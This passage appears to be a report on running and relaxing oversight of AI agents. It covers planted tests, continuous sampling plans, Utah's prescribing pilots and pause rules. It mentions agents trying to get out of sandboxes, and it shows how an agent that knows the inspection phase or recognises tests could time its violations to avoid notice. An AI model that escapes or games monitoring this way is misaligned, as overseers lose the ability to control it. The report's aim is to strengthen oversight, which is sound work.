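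The best remedy is to base tests on real events. An operator that has seen no attempts can replay published incidents using its own tools and file names, or extend precursors from its logs into full attempts. It can then mix the results with real logs and ask someone to pick out the fakes. If that person does much better than chance, the tests need to be more realistic. Known incidents can also test a new search. Anthropic's scan of 481 million logs found all four incidents the company already knew about. That result puts the scan's detection probability at 47% or more, but only for incidents of that kind.

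Reviewers may recognise a test. Suppose they recognise half of the planted cases and catch all of those, but catch only 40% of the rest. The operator will measure a detection rate of 70%, while the true detection probability is 40%. The operator can reduce this risk by varying the cases, planting them at random times and keeping the list from the reviewers and their manager. After each test, it can ask the reviewer whether they suspected anything, and calculate a separate rate for the cases nobody suspected. A monitor built on a language model might also recognise invented transcripts, which is another reason to base them on real logs.

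Failing a test is informative even when everyone recognises it as a test. The nuclear plants that failed before 1998 knew the mock attacks were coming. A pass under the same conditions would have been much weaker evidence.

A more dangerous mistake is to dismiss a real alert as a test. With five planted cases a week and one real attempt among the alerts about every 11 weeks, reviewers would see roughly 50 planted cases for each real one. A reviewer who assumed that every serious alert was a test would almost always be right. OpenAI's responders made a related error with the 27 June alert, which came from a genuine cybersecurity test.

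The operator should not let anyone close an alert with the reason "test". The reviewer should decide as if the case were real, and only then should a program check a sealed list and reveal whether someone planted it. The program should identify planted tests by the exact run, not by a description, so that a real attempt resembling a planted one still goes forward. Airport systems similarly tell screeners that an image was fake after they have responded.

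Frequent testing also makes violations less rare, which can help reviewers catch a larger share of them. The measured detection probability then holds only while the tests continue. An operator that plants 100 cases in one week each January will learn how its reviewers perform that week, but they will probably do worse in June. Planting a few cases every week gives a more representative estimate and helps keep the detection rate high.

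Finally, test results go out of date. In experiments described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one model did an extra task alongside its assigned one while another tried to notice, and detection depended on the relative strength of the two. A monitor that passed its tests in spring may therefore do worse against a stronger agent in autumn, even if the monitor hasn't changed. Anthropic's April figures are also out of date because, by the end of August, the company had extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its agents, where the mix of work may be different.

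An operator should therefore run a batch of tests before it changes its agent's model, its monitor or any filter between the monitor and the reviewers. Thirty cases are enough to show a detection probability of at least 90% if the new system catches them all. If it catches 27, the interval is 74% to 97%, and the operator should use the lower figure until the weekly tests narrow the interval. Some of the 30 cases should stay the same every time so that the operator can compare versions. The rest should be new, because engineers who keep seeing the same cases will tune the monitor to catch them.

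## Deciding when to relax or tighten monitoring

If an operator inspects many runs, knows its detection probability and finds no escape attempts, it has good reason to inspect less. But under the decay rule, it would keep cutting coverage towards zero. It is safer to decide in advance how many clean runs justify a cut, how far coverage may fall and what will raise it again.

### Full inspection first, then a fixed fraction

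Factories have had such a method since 1943, when Harold Dodge published the first *continuous sampling plan*, for goods that come off a production line one at a time. The plan has two settings, a clearance number *i* and a fraction *f*:

1. Inspect every item until *i* in a row have passed.
2. Then inspect a random fraction *f* of the items.
3. When an inspected item fails, go back to step 1.

For a steady defect rate *p* and inspectors who never miss a defect, Decrouez and Robinson, in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*, give the long-run share of items inspected as

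*f ÷ (f + (1 − p)ⁱ × (1 − f))*

With no defects the share is *f*, and it rises towards 100% as defects become common.

The imaginary operator could use this plan for the 500 runs a week that can change live systems, with *i* at 3,000 and *f* at 30%. People would read every log for at least six weeks, at $2,500 a week, and then 150 logs a week for $750. If they caught every attempt in the logs they read, no more than about 4.5 attempts a year would go unread on average, whatever the base rate. This is because there are few attempts to miss when the base rate is low, and the operator is almost always on full inspection when it is high.

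Real readers do miss attempts. Barnes, Hood and Giannini, in *Analytical distributions and statistics for managing import pathway risk*, found that plans designed for perfect detection do not necessarily reduce risk when detection is imperfect. The operator's figures show why:

| Attempts a year | Runs read, perfect readers | Attempts missed | Runs read, readers who notice half | Attempts missed |
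|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 2.8 | 36% | 4.1 |
| 25 | 88% | 2.9 | 64% | 17 |
| 250 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 125 |

If readers notice half of the attempts they review, the number of missed attempts keeps growing, because the plan can't inspect more than 100% of the activity. The operator should therefore measure its detection probability before relying on such a plan.

The plan also works less well for agents than for factory goods. An inspector can throw away a bad part, but reading a log afterwards doesn't undo what the agent did, so dangerous runs still need faster checks.

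The fraction *f*, which serves as the workload's random floor, has to stay above zero because the return to full inspection depends on it. If *f* were zero, no run could fail in step 2, so a workload that had once passed 3,000 runs would be permanently exempt. If *f* is 30% and readers notice half of attempts, they would detect one about 13 weeks, on average, after the base rate rose to one in 1,000.

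### How Australia inspects imports

The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)* applies continuous sampling plans to goods such as dried fruit, raw nuts and prawns. Once an importer has passed a set number of checks in a row, software selects each later entry for inspection with a fixed probability. If an entry fails, the department goes back to inspecting every entry from that importer. The department sets the required number of passes and the inspection probability according to each product's risk, and reviews both regularly.

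Decrouez and Robinson studied a related scheme for imported food. For riskier foods, inspectors check every consignment until five in a row have passed, then 25% until another 20 have passed, then 5%. Five passes are weak evidence, since they rule out only failure rates above 45%. Most of the protection comes from returning to full inspection after a failure, which works well when failures are fairly common. About half of the riskier-food supply routes in the study had estimated failure rates above 5%. Escape attempts are probably far rarer, so an operator needs thousands of passes in a row before relaxing monitoring.

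They also found that simply dividing failures by inspections overestimates the failure rate under such a scheme. By that method, only 4.5% of the riskier-food routes appeared to have failure rates of 2% or less, compared with 17.8% after they corrected for bias. The bias arose because they made the estimate at the end of a full cycle of the plan, and a cycle always ends with a failure. An operator can avoid this by choosing a fixed period in advance and dividing each detection by the coverage at the time.

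In 2016 and 2017 the department tried a simple version of the plan on peat and vegetable seeds, in which importers faced a 25% chance of inspection after ten passes. Rossiter, Mody and colleagues, in *Testing incentive-based drivers for importer compliance*, found little evidence that importers changed their behaviour. But the test was weak because the trial had no control group, few importers took part, and the department had deliberately picked products with little contamination. Importers also skipped far fewer inspections than planned, largely because staff had trouble with the software and with communication.

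The trial's designers had difficulty choosing the settings because Australian law aims to reduce biosecurity risk "to a very low level, but not to zero", and nobody had defined how much contamination was too much. An operator will have the same difficulty unless it first writes down the base rate it can tolerate.

It also has to decide what counts as a pass or a failure. In the trial, faults counted as failures even if they posed no direct biosecurity risk, but for some products the department later counted only direct risks. Document checks also no longer count towards an importer's inspection record, according to the Freight & Trade Alliance, an industry body. An operator should similarly count a run as clean only if someone or something has inspected its log.

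### When the other side knows the rule

Australia publishes its inspection rule, which can help because participants in laboratory experiments before the trial tended to choose suppliers with less contamination when they understood the rules better. Under the trial's settings, an importer that failed an inspection had all of its next ten consignments inspected, instead of an average of 2.5. A contaminated consignment had a one-in-four chance of inspection, so it led to about 1.9 extra inspections on average, plus any treatment. If using a careless supplier saved the importer more than the extra inspections and treatment cost, the rule would not deter the importer. Hester, who worked on the trial, warns that ignoring the incentives that inspection rules create leads to unpleasant surprises.

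Someone who knows which phase the plan is in can also exploit that knowledge. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits how many defects get through when the defect rate varies, but the limit is different. Suppose a contractor behaves well during full inspection, then breaks the rules in every run once sampling begins. With *f* at 30% and readers who miss nothing, about 2.3 violations go unread before the operator catches one, and the contractor then has to behave for another 3,000 runs. That allows about 20 unread violations a year, compared with at most 4.5 if the rate were steady. With *f* at 5%, the contractor gets about 160 unread violations a year.

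The operator should therefore keep the current phase secret. It should treat clean runs under full inspection as weaker evidence of how people, or agents that notice approval prompts, will behave when inspections are rare. Clean random inspections after a cut in monitoring are more informative, so the operator should collect plenty of them before cutting again.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah approved a medical AI pilot that relaxes oversight in fixed steps (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Software from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

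If the physician finds no errors in 100 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, it is about 0.6%. These bounds assume the physician notices every error. If the physician notices only 80% of errors, they rise to 3.8% and 0.75%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500 cases. The pilot limits the harm from such errors by letting the software choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

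Utah required more reviews in an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors in all 1,250, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.24%. A first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal, but a wrong acne cream is likely to do less harm than a mistake with a drug for diabetes or depression. The smaller number of reviews in the later pilot is reasonable on those grounds.

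A third pilot, run by Legion Health, uses software to renew psychiatric prescriptions and adds pass marks for reducing review. DevStyler reports that physicians must agree with the software in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and in 99% of the next 1,000, after which monthly sampling begins. Four disagreements in the first 250 cases would pass, but would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%. Physicians may also agree with the software out of habit.

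An operator should adopt a pass mark as well as a number of cases, because the number of cases alone doesn't establish what result would justify the next step. For escape attempts, the standard should be zero attempts, because a 98% pass mark would allow them in almost 2% of runs.

### What should restart the count

A clean count describes the system that produced it. Before making a change, the operator should decide whether the old count will still apply:

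| Change | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | Restarts the count for every workload that uses it |
| A new tool, password or network connection | Restarts the count for runs that can use it |
| A new kind of work | Gives it a separate count, starting from zero |
| A new monitor, or a new filter on its alerts | Keeps the count but repeats the planted tests before adding to it |
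| Reasoning or messages that are harder to read | Repeats the planted tests and uses the new detection probability |

The last row draws on AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), which used interviews with 25 experts and a literature review to identify more than 20 ways oversight could get harder. Monitoring is easier now because models reason in readable text, but future models might reason in hidden internal states or store memories in a form people can't read. The experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will become dominant, and about whether monitoring only models' actions would prevent enough harm.

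Taylor and colleagues also consider models that keep updating their weights between sessions. Because such a model would have no fixed version, its operator would have to give more weight to recent inspections and might never be able to reduce monitoring by much.

Oversight can also worsen without any announced change. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some of this decline could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the features that oversight depends on. An operator can track a few itself, such as the share of logs with readable reasoning and how often agents mention being tested.

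Restarting the count of 500 live-system runs takes six weeks of full reading and costs $15,000, so teams will be tempted to call a change minor. An operator that changed models every two months would spend about two-thirds of its time on full reading. It could find some problems sooner by having the new model repeat old tasks in a sandbox before release, but agents may behave differently there, so these repeats should not replace the count. For a small change, such as rewording one instruction, the operator could keep the count and check a sample of repeated tasks for new precursors.

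### Precursors as triggers

If the operator waits for an escape attempt before tightening monitoring, the first warning may come with serious damage. Precursors, such as blocked connections, are more common, so a change in their number shows up sooner. Suppose a sandbox blocks an average of 20 forbidden connections a week, and the operator sets an alarm to go off when the weekly count reaches 34. If the blocked connections are independent and the average stays at 20, the alarm will go off about once in seven years. If the average doubles to 40, the alarm has an 85% chance of going off in the first week. In practice, blocked connections come in clusters, so the operator would need a higher threshold to avoid extra false alarms.

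OpenAI found precursors to the Hugging Face breach that began about two months before it. On 8 May 2026, an agent that needed internet access to finish a spreadsheet task tried unsuccessfully to get out through the internal software server. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. A rule that tightened monitoring after either event would have given OpenAI a chance to find the message board early.

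Precursors are easy to pick out afterwards. To know how well one predicts serious attempts, an operator also needs to know how often it leads to nothing, and they can't learn that from a report on one incident. Even events that look closely related may be unconnected. On 26 May, agents in another research workload used exposed access tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a relay there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach.

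Lesser and more serious events can also have different causes. Clearer error messages might halve the number of blocked commands that agents retry, without affecting an agent that is trying to escape. A decrease in precursors is therefore no reason to relax monitoring, but an increase is a good reason to tighten it, because the operator will only have done some unnecessary inspections if the precursor turns out to be unrelated to escape attempts.

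The response to a precursor alarm can be milder than the response to an escape attempt. Australia's scheme inspected most products under a later version of Dodge's plan, in which a single failure leads inspectors to check the next four items. They return to full inspection only if they find another failure then or soon afterwards. Similarly, after a precursor alarm, an operator could read every run of the affected task for a week and return to full inspection if there is a second alarm.

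### When to pause

More inspection is too slow a response when an agent may already be doing harm. After its incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, who may end the experiment. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

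Under this rule, the run stops unless someone can justify continuing. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity test. That would no longer be enough to justify continuing, because an alert about real activity is still correct when the activity comes from a test. But the rule would have applied only if OpenAI had given a scan of its internal network the highest severity. The company is still developing its severity levels, which are meant to cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

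A strict pause rule works only if few alerts trigger it. The operator with 100 mostly false alerts a week could not pause for each one, and its staff would soon look for reasons to dismiss them. If two alerts a week reached the top level and staff could clear one of them in time, the operator would pause once a week. OpenAI is building tools to stop runs by workload, agent or task, which would make each pause less disruptive.

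Someone also has to decide when work may resume. OpenAI resumed its tests in July only two days after taking the compromised server offline. It now plans to specify who may approve restoring a system after an incident.

### Who may approve a reduction

Anyone on call should be able to stop a run or order more inspections. Reducing inspections should require more than one person's agreement, because the team that pays for monitoring benefits immediately from a cut, while any harm may come much later and fall on others.

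Utah has a rule of this kind. The state's Office of AI Policy cannot relax a rule for an AI product by itself and has to work with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Even so, experts' objections can carry little weight. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the Doctronic pilot be suspended, as the law firm Hooper Lundy reported in *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the state sent the next day. By October Utah had added three more pilots, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). An operator should decide beforehand whether a reviewer's objection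 blocks a reduction in monitoring or is only recorded.

AI companies have begun bringing in outside reviewers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

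An outside reviewer can have access and a right to publish without being able to block a cut in monitoring. A veto would protect better against a bad decision, but a reviewer who had approved a cut might find it harder to criticise later. A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to check the evidence and publish any disagreement, while a senior person outside the product team makes the decision. A small company that can't attract an organisation like METR could ask an auditor or a similar company to compare a sample of its inspection records with the logs.

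### A one-page procedure

The operator should keep a separate copy for each workload.

**To relax monitoring:**

1. Write down the highest base rate the workload can tolerate. Divide three by it to get the number of clean effective inspections needed. For one in 500, that is 1,500.
2. Count only inspections since the last restart, using the low end of the interval from planted tests as the detection probability.
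3. Do not cut while a severe alert is open, precursors are above their usual level, or a change that would restart the count is due within a month.
4. Have someone outside the team check a sample of the inspections, and get approval from two people, one of whom does not answer for the product or its budget.
5. Cut coverage by no more than half, and never below the random floor. Leave any automated monitor on for every run.
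6. Collect the same number of clean effective inspections at the new level before cutting again.
7. Set an end date no more than six months away. If nobody renews the reduction by then, coverage returns to its previous level.

**To tighten it:**

| Event | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can show within 30 minutes that a top-severity alert is false | Pause the run and any others like it | Anyone on call |
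| Someone confirms an escape attempt | Return to full inspection and restart the count | Automatic |
| The model, tools, access or kind of work changes | Restart the count for the affected runs at full inspection | Automatic |
| Planted tests show a lower detection probability than assumed | Recalculate the upper bound, and reverse the last cut if it is now too high | Monitoring team |
| Precursors reach the alarm level | Read every run of the affected task for a week, and return to full inspection after a second alarm | Monitoring team |
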